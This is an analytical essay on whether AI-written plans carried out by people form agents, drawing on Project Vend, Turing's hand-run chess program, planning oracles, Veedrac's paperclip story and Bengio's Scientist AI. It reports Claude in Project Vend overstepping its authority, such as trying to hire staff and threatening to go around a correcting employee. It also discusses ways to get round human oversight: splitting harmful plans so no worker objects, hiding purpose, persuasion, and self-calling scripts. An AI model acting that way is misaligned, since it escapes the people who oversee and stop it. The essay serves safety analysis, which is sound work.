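- Claude and a second AI system that acted as its chief executive were ready to agree a price in advance for a large quantity of onions. A member of staff told them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts, and they canceled the plan.
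- After someone reported thefts from the shop, Claude tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the wage was well below California's minimum.
- Claude mistook a vote on the chief executive's name for an election, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to reverse this.

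In each of these cases, the correction came from someone who hadn't been asked to carry out the plan. The staff who objected could see what Claude was proposing, and one of them happened to know an obscure law. Anthropic describes no case in which the people who restocked the shop refused a task, though they had little reason to object to filling a refrigerator.

The shop shows that a language model can direct people for months while they do the physical work and supply some of the judgment. It is weak evidence about how ordinary workers would behave, because everyone knew it was an experiment and many customers were trying to make Claude misbehave.

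### When people would stop a harmful plan

None of these studies measured how often people refuse a harmful instruction from a machine, but they suggest that people are good at noticing problems in front of them, such as a fence, an awkward parcel or an illegal wage. A harm that will happen elsewhere, or only when many people's work is combined, is much harder to notice.

Dividing a harmful plan into small tasks could weaken the safeguard of people objecting to it. Suppose the plan needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of realizing what it is for and objecting. If they decide independently, at least one will almost certainly object. If dividing the work more finely cuts each person's chance to one in 100,000, the chance that anyone objects falls to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that involving more people doesn't necessarily make a plan safer.

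Hiding the purpose makes the source's job harder, however. The player who heard "left" could turn right only because she knew what her partner wanted. People who don't know what a task is for can't adapt well when something goes wrong, so the source has to foresee more problems and write more detailed instructions. Secrecy is therefore easier to maintain for simple, predictable work, such as retyping a DNA sequence, than for running a company. A false purpose may be more dangerous than none, because someone who wrongly believes a package contains medicine will try as hard to get it past a closed road as if it did.

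If a fixed list of instructions depends on one person, that person can stop the plan by refusing. A source that can replan may ask someone else, as Claude threatened to do when the Andon Labs employee corrected it. Pay makes this easier because anyone who refuses gives up the money. In a large labor market, the source needs only enough people who are willing or who don't ask questions, even if most people would refuse. This account of recruitment is a conjecture that Project Vend didn't test.

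Habit could have a similar effect. A packer who has followed thousands of harmless instructions has little reason to examine the next one. Anthropic noticed that its staff gradually stopped trying to trick the shop's AI, partly because having it in the office had come to seem normal. The company brought in reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* to test it instead. This observation is about people losing interest in testing a system and doesn't measure how readily they would obey one.

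Some direct evidence about trust comes from field experiments by Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), reported in UCLA Anderson Review. People thought work assignments were fairer, and worked more productively, when the assignments seemed to come from an algorithm rather than a person. Whether they would follow a harmful assignment is a separate question. Trust can also fall with experience. In the biology trial, people with access to language models thought the models were less helpful in the eighth week than in the second. If a source's instructions usually worked, trust might rise instead, and people would then be less inclined to question its bad plans.

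Persuasion is the hardest of these influences to judge from the available cases. In Project Vend, it was mostly customers who persuaded Claude, talking it into discounts and free goods. A more capable AI might be much better at persuading the people it relies on, and Yudkowsky's concern about manipulation would then apply to the people carrying out the plan as well as to anyone approving it. But getting people to pack boxes more efficiently doesn't show that an AI can get them to do something they believe is wrong.

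People's refusal can be more effective when a system needs them to act. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic deliberately gave Claude no way to pay for goods, so it had to ask a person before every purchase. Anyone who thought a purchase was a bad idea could stop it by doing nothing. A worker who receives one small task from a source that can hire thousands of others has much less power to stop a plan, even if they see what is wrong with it.

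## When a plan and its executors together count as an agent

People sometimes describe workers who follow a machine's instructions as the hardware on which an agent runs. If this is right, it matters little that the machine only wrote the instructions. People have run programs by hand, and some left records detailed enough to show what they themselves added.

### Three people who played for a machine

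Turing's pencil-and-paper chess program is the best documented case. Friedel and Kasparov (2017), in *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, date it to 1948, a year later than the Computer History Museum does. Turing wrote it with his friend David Champernowne, and it scored positions much as Shannon's procedure did. In 1952 he played a game against a colleague, Alick Glennie, working out the program's moves by hand. Each move took him at least 15 minutes, and he lost after 29 moves.

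In 2004, programmers at the chess software company ChessBase wrote the program for a computer, and it chose a different move from Turing's in at least ten places. They suspected they had made a mistake, but Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote another version from Turing's instructions and got most of the same differences.

Turing's first move broke his own rules. He moved his king's pawn two squares and scored this at 4.2 points, but moving it one square scores 4.4. The longer move gains 0.2 points for the extra square and loses about 0.4 because it exposes the king more. The programmer of the ChessBase version thinks that Turing, as a chess player, dismissed the shorter move without calculating it. Champernowne recalled that he and Turing had probably been "a bit slapdash" and made a number of slips.

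Turing lost the game when he took a pawn with his queen and Glennie pinned the queen against the king. Kasparov calls this the machine's blunder, but in Friedel and Kasparov's annotated record of the game, a computer reconstruction of the program rates a rook move higher. If the reconstruction is right, the program lost because Turing made a mistake in running it.

Friedel had asked Donald Michie, who worked with Turing during the war, about the differences, and Michie told him to look for the bug in Turing. Michie had some experience of this kind of work. In 1961 he had built a machine out of 304 matchboxes that learned noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Each box stood for a position that the opening player could face, and held beads whose colors stood for squares on the board. To make a move, the operator found the box for the current position, shook it, and played the square matching the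 bead that rolled to the front. If the machine won, the operator added three beads of the played color to each box used in the game. After a draw he added one, and after a loss he removed the played bead.

The operator did all the physical work but chose none of the moves. Each move was random, with odds that depended on the results of earlier games. The machine improved without anyone, including Michie, having to work out why one move was better than another.

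In March 2016, Aja Huang placed the stones for AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Huang was one of the program's developers and a strong amateur player, but he only had to copy the moves that appeared on his screen. In the second game he played one that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo chose each of its moves during the game, as the machine does in the telephone version of the chess example.

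### An aim that nobody in the group has

Huang presumably wanted AlphaGo to win, but the program would have played the same moves if he hadn't cared. This raises the question of whether a system can have a property that none of the people in it has. Philosophers have argued about this mainly when discussing understanding and consciousness.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle imagined himself in a room with English instructions for answering questions in Chinese. He compares the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and sends out sensible answers without understanding any Chinese. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. The *systems reply* is that the man is only one part, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system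 would then be inside the man, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Block had described a larger version in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). A billion people, linked by radio, follow simple rules and together make an artificial body behave for an hour as if it had a human mind. Block doubted that this nation would have any conscious experience of its own.

Both arguments start from a system that behaves as well as a person does. The question is whether anything inside it understands or feels, and the answer wouldn't change what the system does. If Searle's room haggled over the price of a shipment of rice, the seller would lose the same amount whether or not anything in the room understood Chinese.

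Searle's answer to the systems reply is also much weaker when applied to goals. Suppose a man memorizes Turing's program and works through it in his head while hoping to lose. The whole system is now inside him, yet his moves still tend to win pieces because the program's rules, rather than his wishes, determine them.

A group can divide work so finely that nobody in it knows what the work is for. White has twenty possible first moves in chess. Twenty clerks could each calculate the score of one move from a page of arithmetic that doesn't mention chess, and another clerk could pick the highest number. Together they would compare the moves and choose the best-scoring one without any of them knowing there is a game.

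In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) analyze a more formal example from machine learning, a system with an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each possible action will bring, and its only aim is to predict accurately. The actor's only aim is to pick the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but together they act to get it. If we treat only the critic as an agent, we will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world, a conclusion Kenton and colleagues say is wrong.

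An AI that only gives accurate advice, combined with people who always take the best-rated option, would work in much the same way. The combined system could push hard towards some result even if we found nothing worrying in the aims of either.

### Three tests for agency

The members' aims don't determine what the whole is doing, so we need a test that applies to the whole. I will name three well-known tests after their criteria, which are adaptation, robustness and usefulness for prediction.

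The adaptation test comes from Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse on an icy floor with one square to its left and another to its right. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right, and otherwise it is on the left. The mouse slips 25% of the time and lands on the side it didn't choose, so going right gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice got worse and the mouse slipped 75% of the time, going right would succeed only 30% of the time, so a mouse that knew about the ice would go left.

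The mouse needs some way to find out about the change, such as many earlier attempts on the same ice. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

A system passes the robustness test if it gets back on course after a disturbance. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any of a much larger set of starting states, despite disturbances along the way. He imagines sealing a group of builders in a chamber with food, materials, a blueprint, and suitable instructions and incentives. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. A satellite fails the test because it stays in a different orbit if something knocks it there.

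A system can pass this test without being an agent. Flint counts a growing tree as an optimizing system because it keeps growing towards its full size after losing a branch. He also thinks it is often a mistake to ask which part of a system does the optimizing and compares this to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the prediction test, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). We take the intentional stance towards something when we assume it has beliefs and desires, work out what it should do given those, and predict that it will do that. People play against chess computers this way because tracing the circuits would take far too long. Here, something counts as an agent if we can usefully understand its behavior as an attempt to achieve some objective.

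Some researchers have tried to make usefulness precise by asking whether a goal gives a shorter description of a system's behavior than a list of its actions would. Kenton and colleagues object that if the system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behavior is already too short to compress. They add that the rock in the pipe could count as an agent if we look only at what a system actually does.

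The table applies the tests to the four kinds of plan, assuming that the executors follow their instructions exactly.

| Arrangement | Does it adapt if its actions start to work differently? | Does it get back on course after a disturbance? | Does knowing its goal help us predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | No | Only if the surroundings correct it, like the walls of a tray | Until something unexpected happens |
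| Contingent plan | No, unless it includes a rule for revising itself | Yes, if it has a suitable branch | Yes, in the situations it covers |
| Program that searches | Yes, if the change gets into the model it searches | Yes, if its model can represent the disturbance | Yes, roughly as far ahead as it looks |
| Plan with replanning | Yes, if the source learns of the change and revises the plan | Yes, if the source hears in time and can find a remedy | Yes, as long as the source keeps giving good advice |

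Whether a program's choices adapt to a change in the rules depends on where its model of the game comes from. If someone tells the person working through Shannon's procedure that bishops now move like knights, the list of legal moves changes, and the same calculation leads to different choices. If the program instead contains its own table of how the pieces move, it will keep searching for moves under the old rules.

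### Reacting is different from adapting

The contingent plan does badly on the adaptation test even though it reacts to what happens. Suppose the mouse has a written plan to sniff and then walk towards the smell of cheese, and the smell always shows correctly where the cheese is. The mouse gets the cheese 75% of the time on the original ice but only 25% of the time on the worse ice, because it keeps walking towards the smell as the plan says. An agent would start walking away from the smell and succeed 75% of the time again.

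Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same about most systems trained by trial and error, which stop adapting in this way once training ends.

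A finished book of chess replies fails the adaptation test, but the machine that wrote it would have written different replies under different rules. If the system includes the process that wrote the plan, even a fixed list of actions passes the test, provided that process chose the list for its effects.

Whether to count the process that wrote the plan as part of the agent depends on what we want to know. If we want to know why a plan suits its goal so well, we have to look at the process that selected it. To predict what will happen when nobody can reach the AI that wrote it, we should look at the plan and the people carrying it out. For example, a shop following a plan to cut its prices whenever a rival does may keep cutting them after customers begin to take low prices as a sign of poor quality, because the AI that would have noticed the change is no longer involved.

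The line between reacting and adapting is sometimes unclear, however. A plan could include the instruction "If the room gets colder when you turn the heater on, turn it off instead." This is an ordinary branch, but it handles a change in how an action works.

Whether Michie's matchbox machine adapts depends on the period we look at. During one game the beads give fixed odds for every move, so the machine reacts to its opponent without adapting, but over hundreds of games it does adapt. If someone changed the rules so that three in a row loses, the operator would start adding beads after the new kind of win, and the machine would gradually learn to avoid making lines.

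Michie set all the operator's instructions in advance, including those for adding and removing beads. A finished text can therefore pass the adaptation test if it tells people how to revise what they do, even with no search at run time and no further advice from its author. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which parts of a situation the model includes and how finely it divides them. We therefore can't say whether a written plan is an agent until we specify the period and whether we are including the plan's source.

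### Can anyone measure this?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask whether a system counts as an agent. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to machines, in ways that vary by social setting, rather than a measurable property of an individual system. They add that companies may benefit from calling their products agents, because this can shift blame for harm from the company to the product.

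The warning about blame matters for composites, because "the system did it" could excuse both the people who built the source and the people who carried out its plan. The argument against measurement is less convincing, because two people who disagree about the word "agent" could still agree that the builders replaced the missing walls, or that the thermostat kept running the altered heater. The argument does affect the prediction test, whose result depends on who is predicting. A person with a copy of the book of replies can look up the next move, while the opponent has to guess it from the goal.

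The opposite complaint is that these tests focus too much on what a system does. According to the reference page *Unsuccessful agents*, agency depends on internal structure, so a program that searches for the best action is still an agent where it can't achieve anything, or even if it has no input or output. On this view, a machine could remain an agent after every executor had stopped responding to it. The composite of machine and executors would no longer be doing anything, so a test of the machine's structure and a test of the composite's behavior can give different results about whether there is an agent.

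Recent work on language models suggests a way to measure goal-directedness by degree, instead of with a yes-or-no answer. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) asked how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a given goal. They measured a model's abilities on parts of a task separately, then compared its performance on the whole task with what those abilities should allow. Most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed.

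One could use the same comparison for a composite of a plan and its executors. If a crew can do each step of a plan in isolation but rarely completes the whole plan, something other than a lack of ability is holding it back. The crew might be poorly coordinated, or it might not care whether the plan succeeds.

### An agent running on human hardware

The phrase is accurate for Huang, the twenty clerks, and the trained speakers who repeated a chatbot's words through an earpiece. In each case, another person with the same modest skills could take over without changing the result, and the system would behave the same way if a machine did the work.

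A person executing a program by hand is slow and makes mistakes. The ChessBase version of Turing's program chooses a move in less than five thousandths of a second, at least 180,000 times as fast as Turing did. It also never rejects a move because it looks silly to a chess player. But the University of Manchester's *Kasparov versus Turing* reports that Kasparov beat the program in 16 moves when a computer ran it in 2012, so flawless execution didn't make it a good player.

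Calling Flint's builders hardware is misleading because it credits the plan with their intelligence and motives. Their blueprint shows a finished house but has no instructions for what to do if walls disappear overnight. The builders work that out themselves, and they do so because of the incentives Flint put in the chamber with them. If the pay stopped, the system would probably stop recovering from disturbances, even though the blueprint would be unchanged.

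Calling a plan and its executors one agent is also misleading if the executors have goals that compete with the plan's. Alibaba's packers took larger boxes because the right ones were a nuisance to fill, which a processor wouldn't do. Workers can also strike, steal or deliberately work slowly. Such a composite is better described as several agents who have made an agreement, and it will pursue the plan's goal only as long as the agreement suits them.

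It can be hard to tell these cases apart while everyone's interests agree. When Kenton and colleagues applied their method to a human and a robot with the same goal, it merged the two into a single agent, which they regard as an error and hope to fix. Someone watching a contented crew could make the same mistake, because people who share a goal and people who merely follow orders may do exactly the same things.

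To find out which they are, one would have to change something and watch what happens:

- Disconnect the source and then change how one of the plan's actions works, for example by closing a road that deliveries use. If the composite still finds a way to its goal, the text or the people must be doing the adapting.
- Give the same text to a second crew without telling them its purpose. If they cope with the closed road just as well, the adaptation probably comes from the text. If they get stuck, the first crew's understanding of the purpose was probably supplying it.
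- Change the goal in the text and leave everything else alone. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a tiny change gives it a new target that it pursues just as robustly. Builders who receive a blueprint for a different house will probably build that one instead. They may refuse if the new blueprint is for a wall across their own street.
- Make the plan costly for the people carrying it out, and see how much cost they accept before they depart from it.

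The last two changes matter most for safety. People who build whatever the blueprint shows, however much it harms them, behave like the kind of hardware others fear. But if they will build houses and refuse to build the wall, they are hardware for some goals and an obstacle to others, and no one could tell this from a record of the houses they have built.

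## What it means to call the source of the plan non-agentic

People who call a planning AI non-agentic are usually describing the source alone, without its executors. They may mean any of three things:

- It has no goals about the world, so it doesn't prefer one outcome to another.
- It doesn't execute its plans.
- It receives no feedback, so it never learns what happened when people followed them.

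Each of these can be true of a system when the other two are false. An AI with the goal of making its owner rich might direct a crew who report back every evening. It has a goal and gets feedback, but it doesn't execute its plans. Another AI with the same goal might send one batch of orders to a stock exchange and then shut down. It executes its plan but gets no feedback. A model that only predicts text could be connected to a computer that runs every command it writes and adds the results to its next input. Its output takes effect directly and it gets feedback, but it has no goal of its own.

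In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term *agentic planning* for systems that make plans and carry them out to reach some objective, guided by a model of the world. He adds that a system that can only answer questions may qualify, so giving an answer can count as carrying out a plan. A language model that merely writes an excellent business plan doesn't qualify unless it chooses the plan to promote objectives of its own. This means that two AIs could write the same business plan even if only one of them is an agentic planner.

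Carlsmith doesn't require feedback either, since he allows that a system may plan agentically to take a single action. He counts AlphaGo as agentic, although a person, Aja Huang, placed its stones, and he excludes thermostats, which respond to feedback constantly. His definition therefore depends mainly on whether the system has goals. This suits his purpose of picking out systems that might seek power because power would help them reach their objectives.

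Other definitions give different results. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as software "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". An AI that writes a treatment plan for one patient and then stops seems to fit this definition. But the paper also ranks systems' agency by how far the model controls the program it runs in, from a model whose output the program simply prints to one that writes and runs its own code. The AI that writes treatment plans is at the lowest level of this scale.

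### What a planning oracle leaves out

Arbital's planning oracle, which picks the plan that would turn out best if people carried it out, is an attempt to remove one particular part of agency. Let U be the value of an outcome by the system's own standard, and let do(plan) mean that the system outputs the plan. An agent that can only write text chooses the plan with the highest

E[U | do(plan)]

This is the average value of what happens after it outputs the plan, including the cases in which people ignore it. The planning oracle instead chooses the plan with the highest

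E[U | do(plan), humans obey]

Suppose there are two plans, and that nothing is gained or lost if people refuse.

| Plan | Value if people follow it | Chance that they follow it | Oracle's score | Text-only agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 0.9 | 60 | 54 |

The oracle picks plan A and the agent picks plan B. The agent would also gain from persuasion. If a reassuring cover letter raised the chance of people following plan A to 90%, plan A would score 90 for the agent and beat plan B, whether or not the letter was true. The oracle would gain nothing from the letter, because it scores plan A at 100 with or without it.

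The condition that humans obey removes the oracle's incentive to influence whether people accept the plan, but it doesn't restrict what the plan contains. Even if people usually refuse plan A because it contains a step they are right to refuse, the oracle will recommend it, since refusals don't affect its score. It may therefore propose more alarming plans than the agent would, but it has no incentive to hide what is alarming about them.

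The condition's effect also depends on which humans it covers. If it covers only the operators who read the plan, the plan can still include deceiving regulators, suppliers or workers. If it covers everyone whose help the plan needs, the oracle will ignore the possibility that some of them drop out. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if people finish it and −500 if they stop halfway, like an operation that a surgeon abandons. With a 30% chance of stopping, its expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 500 = −80, but the oracle still scores it 100. An oracle of this kind could produce plans that are dangerous to interrupt, which is a problem for anyone who relies on being able to stop them.

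Like the planner that Ngo imagined advising the people of Pompeii, the oracle reasons about a hypothetical situation, in this case one where the only supposition is that people will obey. Arbital assumes that the oracle makes this calculation, but training a system to do so could be difficult. For example, if its trainers reward it for plans that people went on to adopt, they are rewarding the agent's calculation instead of the oracle's.

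### A plan to ask for another plan

In the comments under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, someone observed that an oracle can't print a reply to everything a chess opponent might do. They suggested that a more useful plan would be to open with the queen's pawn, "observe the board position, then ask for another plan". They wondered whether an oracle may give plans that refer back to itself.

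Such a plan scores very well under the oracle's own rule. People who obey it will come back, so its value includes the value of all the advice that follows. A search for the best single plan may therefore find one that makes people keep consulting the source, even if the source has no wish to be consulted. The commenter's blackmail plan, in which the player asks the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, also ends with a request for another plan.

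Another commenter thought that all really difficult work has this problem. Someone doing experiments in biology can't write down in advance what to do after every result, because a surprising result may call for new concepts. An oracle asked for a plan would have four possible outputs:

- It reports that it found no plan.
- It runs out of memory or time.
- It gives a plan that involves running a reasoner while people carry it out.
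- It asks for observations as they come in, and returns one small step at a time.

An oracle that finds no plan or runs out of time is useless. If the plan includes a reasoner, people need to make sure the reasoner has the right aims. If the oracle instead gives advice at every step, the oracle must have the right aims, and the commenter thinks calling it an oracle only makes people feel safer than they should.

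The commenter allowed that some important tasks may be exceptions to this argument. Curing cancer, for example, might be possible with a huge amount of fast trial and error, which needs no reasoner in the plan. Others thought written instructions could achieve more than the argument suggests. One imagined a chess book that teaches a beginner a hundred new concepts, each of which makes good and bad positions easier to recognize. A critic of this idea replied that the beginner would still calculate slowly, forget things and blunder, which would limit how much even a perfect book could help.

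Another assumption in the argument is that somebody has to build the reasoner. When people carry out a plan, they are already reasoners. A hospital that follows a treatment plan, for example, already has doctors. The four outputs are therefore less worrying for work that people can do once they have good instructions. The argument is much stronger for work beyond human ability, where the reasoner would have to be another AI.

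### A predictor that answers with a script

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) tells a story about a language model whose owner has good reasons to call it non-agentic. The model predicts text extremely well, but it has no wants and no memory between questions. Each time it runs, it can do about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds.

The owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it replies with a short script for a computer to run. The script does the following:

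1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model to write code that puts the idea into practice.
3. It runs the code.

Every question in the script states that the aim is to get the most paperclips and that the script can query the model again. The script is therefore a program that also uses replanning, and a computer executes it.

The owner reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then imagines what could have happened if the owner had run it. The script might have crashed. As printed, it misspells a variable name, so its requests for code would leave out the ideas that the code was meant to implement. It might have placed many orders. Or the output of one call to the model might have pointed out that the programs were poorly coordinated, and suggested passing information from one to the next. In Veedrac's telling, later calls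 rewrite the script, and one branch starts to store results in a database and shuts down the others. The model never changes, and the new system develops "around the model".

Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being very good at finding things that work, because agents are among the things that work. If the model isn't allowed to call itself, it can suggest calling a different model.

Veedrac objects that the owner didn't run the script. An intelligent agent that wanted the owner to run it wouldn't have made it so easy to refuse. Being easy to refuse is a real safety advantage that the planning oracle shares. But its value depends on how often people refuse, and many people now run such loops on purpose. Mitchell and colleagues report that many recent AI agents consist of language models built into larger systems.

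The story makes a convincing case that a predictor without goals or memory can be part of a system that has both. It is much weaker evidence that such a system would organize itself and grow out of control. That would take a long series of successful programs, written by a model with little information about the computer it runs on, and their success is only an assumption in the story.

### Where the memory and the goal are kept

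A source is *stateless* if its answer depends only on its current input, so that nothing carries over from earlier questions. It can still take part in a long campaign if someone sends it the record each time. Write the source as a function f, and suppose that the person calling it includes the goal g and everything that has happened so far. Its answer on call number t is then

a(t) = f(g, a(1), o(1), …, a(t−1), o(t−1))

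Here a(1) is its first answer, o(1) is what people observed after acting on that answer, and so on. The function f never changes, but the equation still describes a full policy because it gives an action for every history of observations.

The source has no memory, feedback or goal of its own, but its input includes a record that serves as memory, observations that provide feedback, and the goal g. If the caller leaves out the observations, the calls produce a fixed plan, one part at a time. If the caller sends only the latest observation, the source can react to it but can't work out from ten earlier moves that the opponent handles knights badly.

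*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues on similar grounds that whether something is an agent depends on where we draw its boundary and how else we choose to describe it. For example, we can say that a system adapts whenever a new input changes its output, but we can also call the same system fixed because it always gives the same output for the same input. A stateless source is fixed in this second sense, even if the person on the telephone gets different advice every hour. Its developer can truthfully say that the model has no memory, although the model and the record together do.

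Statelessness still limits what the source can do by itself. It can't resume a secret line of thought unless it left a note in an earlier answer and somebody sends that answer back. This helps protect against schemes that take many calls, provided readers would notice such a note.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that is designed to be non-agentic (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). One part of it generates theories to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to estimate how likely a given answer is to be true. They say agency has three ingredients, each a matter of degree: intelligence, goal-directedness, and *affordances*, the actions available to a system. They think dangerous agency requires all three. Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent but have no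 goals, and the only action available to it is to state probabilities.

Their standard for having no goals is strict. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal in this sense, but it would have one if its trainers gave twice as much weight to one class as to another.

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, has since developed the proposal. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the predictor "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in the effects of its predictions. Two features of its training are meant to achieve this. The data separate "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write without imitating their aims. The training also never rewards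 a version of the predictor for what happens after people use its answers.

This second feature rules out feedback during training. Someone can still include yesterday's results in today's question, and the developers can add those results to the data for a later training run.

Bengio and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

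Suppose we group all possible predictors by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. To use invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many answers. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

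This resembles Wentworth's argument about harmful plans, except that here the dangerous cases are rare. It has the same weakness, because rarity at the start guarantees little unless we also know what training favors. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training never rewards consequences, and LawZero proposes experiments to test the assumptions. Until someone runs these experiments, the proof shows what would follow if C and R were small, but doesn't establish that they are.

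### Asking Scientist AI for plans

A system that only states probabilities can still help people find a plan. Suppose someone uses it to estimate how likely each of a million plans is to succeed, and a script keeps the plan with the highest estimate. The predictor has no preference among the plans, but the predictor and the script together have searched for one that works. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an actor and a critic jointly pursue a reward that neither aims at alone.

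The 2025 paper accepts that asking for action plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents, even though nobody has given the system a reward to maximize, because picking the most probable plans might work like maximizing one. If the goal is hard to reach safely, the search might also find a loophole in the safety rules. The highest-rated plan may also be one the predictor has overrated. Bengio and colleagues call such plans "false treasures" and hope to make them rarer by averaging over many theories instead of trusting one.

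They also acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps unintentionally, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and reporting what happened. They propose that Scientist AI estimate the risk of harm from each question or answer, and that the system withhold answers that are too risky. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and social coordination.

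Even a predictor without goals can influence events. If it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. A prediction that the bank will survive may also come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which answer the predictor should give. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking about an imaginary world in which the answer has no effect, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. The planning oracle, by contrast, answers on the assumption that people obey its output. For a plan, one could ask what would happen if people got it from someone else and carried it out.

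The 2026 design assigns any agency the system needs, including for creative thought, to separate code that people can inspect. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says this code would handle actions such as searching and using tools. But the safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. LawZero says it is researching agentic extensions.

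Critics doubt that the method will work, and that it would be safe if it did. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. It also questions the aim of building an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. Bengio and colleagues concede that a predictor might have beliefs it can't express in words, and that a hidden optimizer could use them to influence answers that matter for safety. They argue that such an optimizer would either show up in the predictor's explanations or make the predictor less accurate in ways that training penalizes.

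Arbital raised a different objection years earlier. An AI that only outputs probabilities might be unable to decide which thought to pursue next, and so perform too poorly to compete with AIs that can. In LawZero's current overview, the design has a generator that proposes ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. This is a plausible answer to the objection, but it makes the safety of the whole system depend more on how the generator and the surrounding code choose what to consider.

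### Which claims hold for which plans

The table shows which of the three claims can be true of a source whose plans are carried out by people.

| Output | The source has no goals about the world | The source doesn't execute its plans | The source receives no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | Possible | True | True |
| Contingent plan | Possible | True, but it chose the reactions in advance | True, but the executors use feedback |
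| Program that searches | Possible, but the program needs a goal to search for | True, but its program chooses the actions | True, but the program uses feedback |
| Replanning | Possible, but each request can supply a goal | True only in the sense that people make the moves | False |

Whether the source has goals depends on how people built it, and we can't tell from the form of its output. An agent that only outputs text might print a fixed list because it serves the agent's goals, and a predictor with no goals might answer a thousand calls in a row.

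All three claims can be true of a source that writes a fixed plan. They may also be true of a source that writes a contingent plan, but then they are less reassuring. The executors will respond to events without consulting the source, so cutting the source off from feedback doesn't limit how far the plan can adapt.

If the plan is a program that searches, it will keep choosing actions after its source is switched off. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary process, which has a program, from an agent, which has a "policy generator" that works out courses of action at run time. By that standard, following Shannon's chess procedure does not make a person an agent, because the procedure is too narrow. A program that can plan for almost any goal would be a policy generator, and a source that wrote one would give the executors the main part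 of an agent without being an agent itself.

The label "non-agentic" fits least well when the source replans, because it then learns what happened and chooses what people do next, as AlphaGo did when Huang placed its stones. Having people make the moves is a safeguard only if they might refuse. Otherwise, the case for calling the source non-agentic depends on its having no goals, which is the hardest of the three claims to check from outside. Anyone can see who carries out the steps and whether reports go back to the source, but a source without goals and one that is hiding them may give the same advice for a long time.

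## Checking and stopping fixed and adaptive plans

People can read a plan before they start and stop if something goes wrong, even if they can't tell whether the plan's source has goals. How well this works depends partly on the plan's form. Suppose a library is moving 40,000 books to a new building over 20 days. The director asks an AI for a plan and reads it before packing starts.

### What the director can know before the first step

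With a fixed plan, she can see every action, including which shelves the movers empty each day, which van they use and where the books go, but not the effects. The plan may put the atlases on a top floor that is too weak to hold them, and she will notice only if she knows how much weight floors can hold or asks someone who does.

A contingent plan adds instructions for rain, a broken van or a sick driver, so the director has more to read and may never need most of it. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote complete branching plans for tasks on a desktop computer before seeing the screen. The average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, and roughly half of it went unused in a given run. The director still has to read her whole plan, because she doesn't know which parts she will need.

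The branches of an adaptive policy can combine in ways that are hard to foresee. If one of three things can happen each day, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences over 20 days. A person can read three rules in a minute without noticing that the rule for rain stores books in a garage and the rule for a broken van requires the same garage to be empty.

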